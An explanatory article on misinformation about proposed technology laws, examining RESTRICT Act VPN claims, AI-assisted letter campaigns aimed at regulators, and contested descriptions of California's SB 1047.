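# Misinformation about proposed technology laws, and how well it is corrected

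## What counts as misinformation about a proposed law?

Misinformation about a proposed law is a false or misleading account of what a bill or draft regulation contains, who is behind it, or what it would do. It differs from other political misinformation in that it can be checked against a text, and that text keeps changing. An accurate statement about a bill can therefore become false when the bill is revised.

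### How a bill becomes law, and who reads it

In the US Congress, a member introduces a bill and the chamber refers it to a committee. The committee can hold hearings and rewrite the text, but it usually does nothing. If the committee sends the bill on, the full House or Senate debates it, may amend it again, and votes. The other chamber goes through the same steps, and the two settle any differences in wording. The President then signs or vetoes the bill, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. State legislatures work in much the same way, with a governor in place of the President. Bills that have not become law when a two-year Congress ends expire, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

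One bill number can therefore cover several texts, so official copies carry a label and a date. For example, U.S. Congress' *Mitigation Action and Watermen Support Act of 2026* (2026) is labeled "Reported in House" and dated 23 February 2026, which means a committee has already dealt with it and may have changed it. Descriptions of a bill can also go out of date. In spring 2024 the Congressional Research Service (2024), the nonpartisan staff who write legal and policy analyses for Congress, had to replace a passage saying that the House had passed a TikTok bill in March with one saying that Congress had enacted it in April. Different bills can also share a title. The RESTRICT Act of 2023 dealt with foreign-owned technology in the United States, while PolicySoup's *RESTRICT Act* (2025) summarizes a bill on exports of AI chips.

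Congress passes a statute giving a government agency power over some subject. The agency then publishes a proposed rule, normally takes public comments, and issues a final rule that binds people much as a statute does. Courts can strike down the rule if the agency exceeded its powers. The difference between a statute and a rule matters when checking claims about a bill, because many bills forbid very little themselves and instead give an agency the power to forbid things. The details a citizen would care about do not exist until the agency writes them.

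Lawmakers often vote without having read the text. In *Legislating while Learning*, a dissertation on how legislators form positions, Zelizer (2018) quotes Senator Jon Tester complaining that he received the 479-page 2017 tax bill a few hours before the vote. Zelizer also describes West Virginia legislators who meant to give teachers a smaller raise but voted for the wrong version and gave them the full one. Zelizer, who went on to test staff briefings in field experiments, blames institutions more than lazy individuals, because modern policy is too complicated for any one person to master.

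In 2025, the House passed a large tax and spending bill that included, on pages 278 and 279, a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. PolitiFact reported that Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill, later wrote that she would have voted no had she known about the ban. She said that members get the full text very close to the vote, according to Latin Times' *Marjorie Taylor Greene Admits She Didn’t Read Trump Spending Bill*, and that she had trusted her Republican colleagues, according to FOX 13's *MTG says again she will oppose Trump's Big Beautiful Bill*. Political scientists call it cue-taking when people decide their position on a bill by following a trusted colleague or figure.

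Congressional aides describe a general shortage of time to understand legislation. In a Congressional Management Foundation survey of senior staff, with figures published by Brookings, 67% said it was very important that members have adequate time and resources to understand legislation. Only 6% were very satisfied that members do, and 62% were dissatisfied.

### Five kinds of statement

People who complain of "lies about the bill" usually mean several different things. There are five kinds of statement to separate, because a fact-checker can respond differently to each.

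- A mischaracterization is a statement about what a proposed law contains or does that its text, read with ordinary legal meaning, does not support.
- An outdated claim was true of an earlier version of a bill and is false of the current one. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that went through repeated amendment in 2024, gave plenty of scope for these.
- A disputed reading is a statement about a clause on which competent lawyers disagree, so that it is neither plainly true nor plainly false.
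- A forecast is a prediction of a law's effects, such as that startups will leave the state. The text alone cannot confirm or refute it.
- A false claim about authorship or support gets wrong who wrote the bill, who pays for the campaign around it, or who backs it.

Disputed readings of a bill and forecasts of its effects are legitimate in political argument. They become misleading when a speaker presents them as settled fact, which happens often. A fact-checker who labels them "false" also treats an open question as settled.

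None of the five depends on the speaker's motives. Many writers use "misinformation" for any false claim and keep "disinformation" for one that the speaker knows to be false. Disinformation is very hard to establish because it requires evidence of what the speaker knew at the time, such as an internal email or a private remark that contradicts the public one. Such evidence comes out in leaks and lawsuits, and most arguments over bills produce neither. Repeating a claim after someone has corrected it suggests that the speaker knows it is false, but the speaker may have missed the correction or thought it wrong.

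A false claim about a bill may be an honest mistake. On Fox News in 2023, when the host, Jesse Watters, attacked the RESTRICT Act, Senator Lindsey Graham replied, "I don't think I support the RESTRICT Act." LegiScan's *US SB686* (2023) lists him as a co-sponsor. But he seems to have been confused. In the exchange in Mediaite's *‘You Gotta Be Kidding Me, Senator’*, he wondered aloud which of two bills Watters meant and promised to come back with a better answer. It would also have been odd to lie about this when Watters had the public record.

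### Legislative fact-checking

Legislative fact-checking means checking claims about a proposed law against its text and the evidence, whoever does it. Those who do it include:

- legislative analysts, the nonpartisan officials who explain bills to lawmakers in a committee, a research service or a budget office;
- think tanks, research organizations that publish their own analyses of bills, often with a policy position to defend;
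- fact-checkers, journalists who take a single claim and rate it;
- explainer journalists, who report what a proposal contains and how it would work, instead of only who is for and against it;
- sponsors and governments, who answer critics of their own proposals, often in a myth-and-fact sheet that lists opponents' claims as myths and replies to each;
- courts, which can settle what a clause means, though usually only once it is law.

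The work itself follows the same order whoever does it:

1. Identify the version of the text and its date.
2. Quote the clause on which the claim depends.
3. Read the definitions, since bills often give ordinary words unusual meanings.
4. Ask who is covered and what penalty applies.
5. Label whatever remains as forecast.

### Would the RESTRICT Act have jailed people for using a VPN?

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and John Thune, a Republican, introduced the RESTRICT Act on 7 March 2023. It would have let the Secretary of Commerce review and prohibit dealings with technology linked to six "foreign adversaries", including China, and TikTok was widely understood to be the first target. A VPN, or virtual private network, is an encrypted connection that can hide a user's location, so people could use one to get around a national ban. According to the Daily Dot, an article published on 28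 March on the cryptocurrency site BeInCrypto helped spread the claim that VPN users could face 20 years in jail under the bill. In an Instagram video two days later, the claim had become a minimum of 20 years. By 11 April, another reel was warning of a felony charge and a $1 million fine "for having a VPN".

Everyone arguing about the RESTRICT Act in spring 2023 was arguing about the same version of the bill. U.S. Congress' *Restricting the Emergence of Security Threats that Risk Information and Communications Technology* (2023) is the text as introduced, and the timeline in Congress Docket's *RESTRICT Act* (2023) shows that the bill never moved past referral to the Senate Commerce Committee.

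The text of the bill, as copied in AGORA's *RESTRICT Act* (2023), does not include the word "VPN". The claim about VPNs depends on section 11, which makes it unlawful to violate any order issued under the Act, or to take any action "with intent to evade" its provisions. The Hill's *Why a bill that could ban TikTok is raising privacy concerns* explained at the time that the evasion clause was at the centre of the dispute.

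The definitions then widen the clause considerably. A "transaction" includes the "use" of any communications technology, and it comes under the Act if a company subject to a foreign adversary's jurisdiction has any interest in it. Watching TikTok would therefore qualify, but running an ordinary American VPN for some other purpose would not. "Person" means "a natural person", which, taken literally, excludes companies, although the words "if a natural person" in the penalty clause imply that companies are included. This poor drafting does little to support the argument that the bill was aimed only at companies.

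A person who "willfully" committed one of the unlawful acts would have faced a fine of up to $1 million, up to 20 years in prison, or both. The bill also included a civil fine of up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The viral posts focused on prison, but the civil fine did not require willfulness and would have been much easier to impose.

Nothing in the bill bans TikTok. Before any user could be penalized, the Commerce Department would have to find that the app posed an "undue or unacceptable risk" and issue an order against it. The order might apply to users, or it might only remove the app from app stores. The bill also exempts Commerce from the usual duty to take public comments, so nobody could know in 2023 what the order would prohibit. A user would then have to willfully evade the order, and a prosecutor would have to think the case worth bringing.

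The sponsors flatly denied this. Lead Stories' *RESTRICT Act COULD Impose $1M Fine, 20-Year Prison Term For TikTok Access* (2023) reports that Warner's communications director, Rachel Cohen, said criminal penalties applied only to someone engaged in "sabotage or subversion" of communications technology, causing "catastrophic effects" on critical infrastructure, or interfering in a federal election. Those phrases come from section 3 of the bill, which lists the risks that would let Commerce act. The list ends with a catch-all for any other undue risk to national security or Americans' safety, and section 11, which defines the crimes, has no such threshold. Cohen had given Newsweek much the same answer in March, and Reason's *Could the RESTRICT Act Criminalize the Use of VPNs?* had pointed out on 29 March that the bill's list was broader. She repeated her answer to Lead Stories on 1 May. She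 may not have seen the article, or may have read the bill differently; the public record doesn't show which.

Thune went further on the Senate floor, saying that only companies could face prosecution (Office of Senator John Thune, *Thune Discusses Bipartisan Effort to Tackle Foreign-Adversary Technology Threats Like TikTok*, 2023). But the bill provides for imprisoning individuals, and the two senators' newspaper column had mentioned "corporations and executives".

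Lead Stories asked three law academics who were not involved in the fight over the RESTRICT Act whether someone could be prosecuted under it for using a VPN to reach a prohibited service. Anupam Chander of Georgetown concluded, "much to my surprise", that such a person could technically be charged, but could not imagine a prosecutor doing it. Kyle Langvardt of Nebraska agreed that it was possible in principle, if Commerce first judged such a measure necessary, but called actual prosecutions "fanciful". Chinmayi Sharma of the University of Texas thought the bill focused on transactions by entities, and that extending its vague language to individuals was "not obvious". Techdirt's *Senator Warner’s RESTRICT Act Is Designed To Create The Great Firewall* (2023) strongly criticized the bill, but even it called the VPN story an exaggeration, while conceding that the wording could be read that way.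 The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group opposed to the bill, answered "Potentially", but mistakenly gave the maximum sentence as 25 years.

The argument therefore contained at least six separate statements.

| Statement | Who made it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Having a VPN would be a felony | Instagram reel | Mischaracterization |
| The minimum sentence is 20 years | Instagram video | Mischaracterization |
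| Using a VPN to reach a banned TikTok could bring up to 20 years | Critics of the bill, some independent lawyers | Disputed reading |
| Only sabotage, catastrophic effects or election interference could bring criminal penalties | Warner's office | Mischaracterization |
| Only companies could face prosecution | Thune | Mischaracterization |
| No individual user would be prosecuted | Thune | Forecast |

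The forecast in the last row was probably right, since all three academics thought prosecutions unlikely or declined to predict them. But Thune could not bind a future Commerce Secretary or Attorney General, and it was fair for critics to judge the bill by what it would permit.

A verdict also depends on which wording the checker picks. *Would the RESTRICT Act criminalize the use of VPNs?* (Swann, 2023), a PolitiFact check, rated the reel about "having a VPN" Mostly False. Lead Stories rated the video about using a VPN to reach banned content partially true. Anyone who saw only the two verdicts would think the fact-checkers disagreed about the law, when they had checked different sentences.

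In July 2023 Warner told Reuters that lawmakers had a set of amendments to make the bill "explicitly clear" on the points critics had raised, including the one about individual Americans (Shepardson 2023, *US lawmakers considering changes to TikTok bill*). He also blamed TikTok's lobbying for slowing the bill down. No amended version appeared, and the bill expired when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

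In March 2024, screenshots of the BeInCrypto headline circulated on Chinese social media as though they described the new TikTok bill, which became law that April. Annie Lab (2024), a fact-checking project in Hong Kong, traced them to the 2023 bill and found that neither bill's text explicitly discusses VPNs. Strictly, an outdated claim concerns an earlier version of the same bill. This headline was about a different bill, but checking the date and bill number first catches both kinds of error.

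## How does a false claim about a bill reach the people who vote on it?

The story about VPNs and the RESTRICT Act spread mostly among people who had no vote on the bill. To affect a law, a false claim has to reach legislators or the staff who advise them, and it usually does so through someone they already trust. Political scientists have tested parts of this process, especially how legislators copy one another and how badly they judge public opinion. The only evidence on the earlier steps comes from individual campaigns, so any explanation of why nobody checks is partly guesswork.

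### From a first statement to a settled fact

A fight over gas heating in Southern California is a useful example because reporters obtained the regulator's records. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which covers Orange County and much of Los Angeles, Riverside and San Bernardino counties, voted 7–5 against two rules meant to reduce smog. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Government Technology's reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the rules would have charged manufacturers, distributors and installers fees starting at $100 on new gas furnaces and $50 on new gas water heaters, and set sales targets for electric models.

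The first description of a draft law often comes from someone who stands to lose by it, because that person has the best reason to read it early. In its *Comments on Proposed Amendments to Rule 1111 and Rule 1121* (2024), written eight months before the vote, the region's gas utility, SoCalGas, told the board that the amendments "will require" millions of residents to replace about 10 million units as these wore out, and that all new buildings would need fully electric space and water heating. Most people who hear such a description have not read the draft and have nothing to compare it with. A simple threat also has an advantage over any correction because it is shorter. The warning that regulators are coming for gas furnaces fits in one line, while the accurate version has to cover manufacturers, fees, sales targets and dates.

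An organization that dislikes a bill can then draft a letter and invite others to sign it. Signing takes little effort, and the deadline may be a day or two away. A small trade group or charity rarely has a lawyer free to read the bill in that time, so it goes by who drafted the letter and who else has signed. A letter with eighty signatures can therefore reflect one person's reading of the bill, possibly of an old version.

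An op-ed by an eminent scientist or former official has a similar effect on general readers, who assume the writer has read the bill. Even if they have, someone who knows a technology well can still misread a statute, and an opinion editor who checks names and dates may not check a paraphrase of a penalty clause.

Politicians then repeat the claim and cite the op-ed or the letter, as Nancy Pelosi cited the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li when opposing California's SB 1047 in 2024. Their aides could check the claim against the bill, but it comes from an ally and they have other bills to work on. A reporter can quote the politician accurately, so the claim can appear in a careful news story without anyone reading the bill.

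Campaigners can then present the officials as independent support. Matt Klink, the consultant behind the email campaign against the gas rules, told the Los Angeles Times that almost 40 local governments, a Democratic candidate for governor and almost 100 business and community groups had opposed them. Such a list may reflect many separate judgments or very few, and a board member has no time to find out by asking each council which draft it read.

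After the bill is amended, the letters and op-eds about the earlier version stay online without a note of the change, and opponents have little reason to publicize a concession. At the June meeting, some speakers called the gas rules a mandate, and officials answered that people could still have bought gas appliances. If SoCalGas had described the 2024 draft correctly, the "mandate" claim was outdated by then. Opponents could still argue that the fees would eventually push everyone to electric heating, but that is a prediction about the rules' effects.

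Supporters' claims can reach legislators the same way. A senator who trusted Warner's office on the RESTRICT Act's penalties would have had little reason to look up section 11.

### How positions spread among legislators

In 1971 the Texas House unanimously passed a resolution praising Albert DeSalvo, the Boston Strangler, for his "outstanding career of public service" and his "unconventional techniques involving population control and applied psychology". As Zelizer recounts, the sponsor meant it as a prank on his colleagues and tabled it after the vote.

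That resolution was ceremonial, and nobody had much reason to read it. Legislators have more at stake on ordinary bills but hardly more time. The studies that Zelizer reviews suggest that legislators have too much information and don't know which of it to trust. Even specialists struggle to understand bills. In the Niskanen Center podcast *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), the political scientist Christian Fong recalls reading bills to decide how he would vote and being unable to make sense of about three quarters of them.

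Following a knowledgeable colleague is a reasonable answer to this problem. In interviews, legislators have said that cues from colleagues matter to between 40% and 75% of their votes, but an estimate from observed votes is nearer 10%. Neither figure is very reliable. Legislators tend to befriend people who already agree with them, so two friends who vote alike may not have influenced each other.

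Zelizer got around this with two field experiments, reported in *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019). He worked as an unpaid intern for the veterans' caucus of an unnamed Southern state legislature. In 2015 he met about 75 legislators and briefed each of them on four bills drawn at random from a set of 16. Each briefing consisted of a one-page research report and about 15 minutes of discussion. He repeated the experiment in 2016. Most legislators shared a suite with one or two colleagues, and their assistants sat together in a common room. Zelizer could therefore check whether legislators were more likely to cosponsor a bill when an officemate had been briefed on it. Because he assigned the briefings at random, friendship between officemates could not explain a difference.

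A briefing persuaded roughly one legislator in 20 to cosponsor. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Zelizer put the effect on officemates at about 80% of the direct effect, or eight officemates for every ten legislators a briefing convinced. In an alternative analysis in Zelizer's *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”* (2018), cosponsorship rose by 5.3 percentage points with a legislator's own briefing, 3.6 points with an officemate's, and 12.1 points with both. The last figure is larger than the other two combined, but the margins of error in this analysis are wide enough for chance to explain the difference. Zelizer concludes that cues from colleagues add to other information instead of replacing it, which would help a claim that reaches a legislator both directly and through a colleague.

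The officemate effect is less certain than it appears from the headline figure. It was 0.0 in the 2015 experiment, so the evidence of copying comes almost entirely from 2016. That year Zelizer also tested briefings by an interest-group advocate, which had little direct effect.

Legislators who had received a briefing began to sign on around the eighth or ninth week of the session, and their officemates around the tenth or twelfth. Zelizer thinks the officemates saw what their colleagues did and copied it. Someone who copies a position this way never sees the reasoning behind it, so they cannot notice a mistake in it. But Zelizer's briefings gave accurate information about popular veterans' bills. He warns against applying the result to prominent, contested bills, where legislators know more and he expects much less copying.

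Members of Congress also seem to take voting cues from colleagues on the relevant committee. *Expertise, Networks, and Influence in Congress* (Fong, 2020) studied members who joined a committee partway through a Congress, usually because someone had died, resigned or moved. Most members join at the start, when a great deal else is changing. After a member joined, colleagues who regularly cosponsored that member's bills voted with them about 3.9 more times over the session on the committee's subjects. This is a small increase among hundreds of votes, but these colleagues already agreed with the member 73% of the time, which left limited room for an increase. A false claim that convinces a member of the relevant committee therefore probably does more damage than one that convinces a member outside it.

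### How legislators and their staff misjudge the public

Legislators also want to know what voters think of a bill, and campaigns can mislead them about that. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) surveyed 101 senior staff from 91 congressional offices in August 2016. In follow-up interviews, staff said that offices generally log every call, email and letter in a database, and that the tallies for and against a bill often influence the advice on how to vote.

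Despite this counting, staff poorly estimated opinion in their own districts and states on all five policies in the survey. Of those who answered, 91% underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it.

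Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also asked staff to imagine that 2, 20 or 200 letters about a bill had arrived. When the writers were employees of a large local company, 62% of staff thought the letters were at least somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34% for letters from ordinary constituents and 29% for letters from members of a nonprofit group. If an employer misdescribes a bill to its workers and asks them to write in, staff may therefore take their letters more seriously than accurate letters from a citizens' group. The exact percentages are unreliable because each group had only 17 to 36 people and only 9.6% of the staff contacted took part.

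The usual direction of these errors is less clear. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, surveyed 3,765 politicians and found that state politicians of both parties overestimated support for conservative policies in 2012 and 2014. More recent research by Alex Furnas, which he discussed with the Niskanen Center, confirms that political elites project their own opinions onto the public but offers less support for a general conservative bias. The congressional survey did not ask about technology bills. Voters probably have weaker opinions on those, so a few hundred letters might have more influence.

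Offering legislators better data on their constituents' opinions has not helped much. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 legislators to open an online dashboard of those opinions, built from a large 2016 survey. In the first experiment 11% opened it, and in the second 2.3% did. Those who opened it were no more accurate about their constituents' views afterwards.

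Kalla and Porter suggest that elected officials may resist factual information. Lack of time would explain the unopened dashboards equally well, but not why the people who looked learned nothing. Legislators do sometimes respond to a correction put directly in front of them. *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices* (2023) reports a survey experiment with 534 state legislators, in which accurate information about the other party's voters reduced support for such practices.

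### What AI has changed

Fake letters mislead officials about who holds an opinion, but they can still describe a bill accurately, and real constituents can repeat false claims about it. Repeated wording used to expose fake campaigns, as it did with millions of comments in the 2017 net neutrality proceeding. Language models remove that clue because they can write a different letter for every supposed sender.

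Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes an experiment in which Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether legislators would notice that emails were written by AI. In 2020 they sent 32,398 emails on six subjects to about 7,200 state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the others after training on the students' work. Legislators replied to the AI's emails almost as often as to the students', with a gap of 2% overall. The gap was about 4% on policing, taxes and reproductive rights, and there was no significant difference on guns, health or education. At least one recipient grew suspicious because "Rebecca Johnson" described herself as a single father.

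In the experiment, legislators' offices answered machine-written letters much as they answered human ones. This is weaker evidence that the letters influenced legislators, since an aide can reply to a letter without ever mentioning it to the legislator, and Kreps and Kriner did not measure votes. However, GPT-3 is now very old, and current models would be less likely to make mistakes such as describing Rebecca Johnson as a father.

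The best-documented recent American case is the campaign against Southern California's gas rules. The regulator normally receives a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The agency's cybersecurity team wrote to a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two had sent a message and three knew nothing about the one sent in their name.

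Those answers are good evidence that some emails were sent in the names of people who had not agreed to them, but five replies are too few to estimate how many. CiviClick's chief executive said that the company had contacted more than half a million people from its own database, so many of the messages could be genuine. No one has established that AI wrote them, either. Despite the headline on the reprint, the Los Angeles Times could not determine how the campaign had used AI, and CiviClick did not answer its questions.

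Insiders at the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. But a federal prosecutor had also threatened to challenge any ban or penalty in court, and many residents who spoke at the meeting were worried about the cost. The vote was 7–5, so any of these could have affected the outcome. Klink would not say who paid for the campaign. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of SoCalGas. That connection raises the possibility that the utility paid, but doesn't show that it did. Canary Media reported that environmental and health advocates were pressing state and local officials to investigate.

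Accusations elsewhere have less evidence behind them. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the group had been fighting a rule that would phase out gas water heaters around San Francisco, and that it claimed victory when regulators recommended a delay. The donation and the delay do not establish that AI wrote the comments on the rule or that the comments caused the delay. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) calls the messages against renewable energy only "seemingly fake".

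The evidence of automated interference is stronger in Britain, although the technique was cruder. The health department ran a consultation on smoking and vaping in October 2023, and its bot-detection checks identified 76% of the 118,756 responses as fraudulent. Almost all of the fraudulent responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Without them, 79.6% of respondents supported the plans, according to press reports of a University of Edinburgh study described in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026). *AI bots are now trying to sabotage public health policies* (Sarwar, 2026) quotes the researchers as calling it the first documented case of large-scale "automated/bot interference" in a formal public health consultation. The bots mainly answered multiple-choice questions, which doesn't require a language model, so the evidence doesn't show that AI was used,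 as the headlines claimed.

AI can burden officials even when every sender is real. In April 2026 Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, who hears appeals over access to environmental records, stopped accepting them by email. In internal messages published in TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026), one official warned that some appeals were so long that staff risked "missing something or misinterpreting it". The office said it had no evidence of automated appeals. Longer letters would leave legislative staff less time to check each claim against the bill. Officials might also start to discount genuine letters because they suspect a machine wrote them. Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025), in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, set out to study how awareness of AI changes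 how people treat political messages.

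## What was said about California's SB 1047, and what did the bill say?

The main opponents of SB 1047 wrote under their own names, whereas officials were unsure who had sent the emails against Southern California's gas rules. The opponents also dated most of their statements, so a reader can compare those with the version of the bill current at the time.

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and guard against those risks. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it on 7 February. According to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the Assembly passed it 48–16 on 28 August and the Senate passed it 30–9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

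### What the final version required

The text that went to Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied only to "covered models". Until 2027, these were models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, using computing power that cost over $100 million at market prices. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) put the operations threshold at roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the operation thresholds every year, but it could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

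Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol describing its tests and safeguards. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent that. The developer could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little supervision and did something that would be a crime if a human did it. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

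The Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, but only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions of the bill:

| Date in 2024 | Main features for the arguments below |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Bill as introduced |
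| 20 March, 8 April, 16 April, 30 April, 16 May | Threshold of 10²⁶ operations or equivalent performance, with no dollar figure; exemption for developers who could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability |
| 5 June | $100 million threshold added; "reasonable assurance" replaces the older phrase; openly licensed models left out of the shutdown rule |
| 20 June | Exemption abolished; shutdown rule rewritten; outside audits compulsory |
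| 3 July | Version in force during most of the public campaign |
| 19 and 22 August | "Reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance"; perjury removed; $10 million floor for fine-tuning; shutdown rule limited to models the developer controls |
| 3 September | Final copy for the governor |

### Did developers have to prove their models safe?

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) campaigned harder against SB 1047 than anyone else. On 19 June it published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview with one of its partners, Anjney Midha. Midha (2024) claimed that developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for any of the hazardous capabilities in the bill. He called this an impossible standard, arguing that nobody can prove a negative.

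The 5 June version, in force that day, required "reasonable assurance", which "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". A developer could claim an exemption from most of the bill if it had reasonable assurance that its model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Otherwise, it needed a safety protocol and reasonable assurance that its safeguards would prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Neither route required proof that misuse was impossible, so Midha mischaracterized the bill.

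Midha may have been remembering an older version. Until June, a developer who wanted the exemption had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, which is stricter than "reasonable assurance" and easier to misremember as a requirement for proof. But in the same interview he discussed the $100 million threshold, which was added in the same amendments as the definition of reasonable assurance.

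Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, made a similar mistake in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. It wrote that anyone developing a covered model had to affirm that the model had no hazardous capability. Developers had to affirm this only if they chose to claim the exemption, which the amendments of 20 June abolished.

The California Chamber of Commerce, a separate organization, made a better argument, which was that a company seeking the exemption had to judge a model before training it, when there was nothing to test. The Assembly's privacy committee agreed and removed the exemption. But the Chamber was wrong to add that this problem stopped companies from training frontier models altogether, since they could train under a safety protocol.

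The claim persisted after these changes. In early August, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune that coders would have to "predict every possible use of their model". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists this statement among the errors about the bill. The bill required developers to consider only unreasonable risks of a short list of catastrophic harms.

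Andreessen Horowitz's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter to Wiener dated 2 August and signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, was more careful. Ramaswamy acknowledged the "full certainty" sentence but complained, fairly, that the bill defined reasonable assurance only by what it was not. The Legislature then replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", which courts have been interpreting for centuries. Brookings thought the result was probably less rigorous about safety but gave developers more legal certainty.

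### Could a developer go to jail for failing to foresee misuse?

In June 2024 the startup accelerator Y Combinator organized a letter claiming that AI developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento*, a Politico newsletter issue from 21 June 2024, reported that the letter was addressed to the chairs of two Assembly committees. More than 130 startup founders signed it, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*.

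The letter mischaracterized a real clause in the bill, which required a covered developer to certify its compliance every year under penalty of perjury. Chamber of Progress correctly noted that perjury in California carries up to four years in prison. But a person commits perjury only by willfully stating something they know to be false, so an executive who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed it. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the certificate, so an ordinary programmer would not have signed one.

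Wiener (2024) wrote on 1 July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." In its August letter, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) accepted that perjury requires purposeful conduct but argued that the statements the bill required were imprecise. It said officers would have to swear to the "nature and magnitude" of harms that had not happened, and might be prosecuted for leaving out an unlikely one. It also predicted that lawyers would advise listing every imaginable risk, which would make the certificates less informative.

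I find the second argument stronger than the first, because leaving out a risk you honestly consider negligible is not a knowing falsehood either. Lengerich, a startup founder, put the underlying objection well in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. He thought perjury suited statements about the past, and doubted that it could work for predictions about a general-purpose technology. A prosecutor with a grudge might also have opened an investigation even with little chance of a conviction. In August the Legislature replaced the sworn certificate with a statement of compliance and removed the reference to perjury.

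### Would the shutdown rule have ended open-source AI?

Developers of open-source AI models publish the models' parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. After that, the developers cannot switch off other people's copies. If the bill had required them to be able to do so, they could not have legally released covered models this way.

The claim that SB 1047's shutdown requirement covered copies of a model on other people's computers depends on the date more than any other claim about the bill. The California Legislature's text of 8 April defined a full shutdown as stopping all copies and derivatives of a model on computers "within custody, control, or possession of a person". It did not limit "a person" to the developer, so early critics had some reason to fear that it covered other people's copies. That wording lasted until the 5 June amendments. Brookings claims that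 earlier versions unambiguously required developer control, but the 8 April version did not.

The June 5 version limited the shutdown rule to machines controlled by the original developer or a computing-cluster operator. It also excluded models that a developer had released on standard terms without negotiating with each user, as open-source developers do. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* described this exclusion at the time as a response to open-source developers. For about two weeks, the claim that the shutdown rule would end open-source AI plainly misdescribed the bill.

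The committee then tried to simplify the definition of a full shutdown but made it less clear. From 20 June, the term meant stopping any of three things: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Only the last item mentioned control. Supporters could point out that the bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a downloaded copy would fall under the last item and the developer would not have to shut it down if it did not control it. Andreessen Horowitz read the middle item literally and concluded that the rule applied to every covered model, whoever controlled it. The clause was badly drafted, and both readings are reasonable.

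Li's article came out while the bill still had this wording. Her claim that the "kill switch" would "devastate the open-source community" combined a disputed reading of the bill with a forecast. On 11 August, Wiener told Representative Zoe Lofgren that "the bill is clear" about models no longer in the developer's possession (Wiener, 2024, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*). He was wrong to treat the matter as settled. The Legislature settled it less than two weeks later by adding "controlled by a developer" to the middle item.

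Another part of the bill gave opponents a stronger argument about open source. It also made the developer of a covered model responsible for taking precautions against harm from modified copies. Someone who fine-tuned a model took over that responsibility only after using 3 × 10²⁵ operations, almost a third of the computing power needed to train a covered model. The privacy committee doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across all modifications below that threshold, since a few dozen examples can begin to change a model's behavior. According to Brookings, a determined person could strip the safeguards from the open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore have decided that releasing a dangerous model openly was careless in itself. Meta, which released its Llama models openly, argued that developers would hold models back for fear of liability, a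 forecast based on what the bill required.

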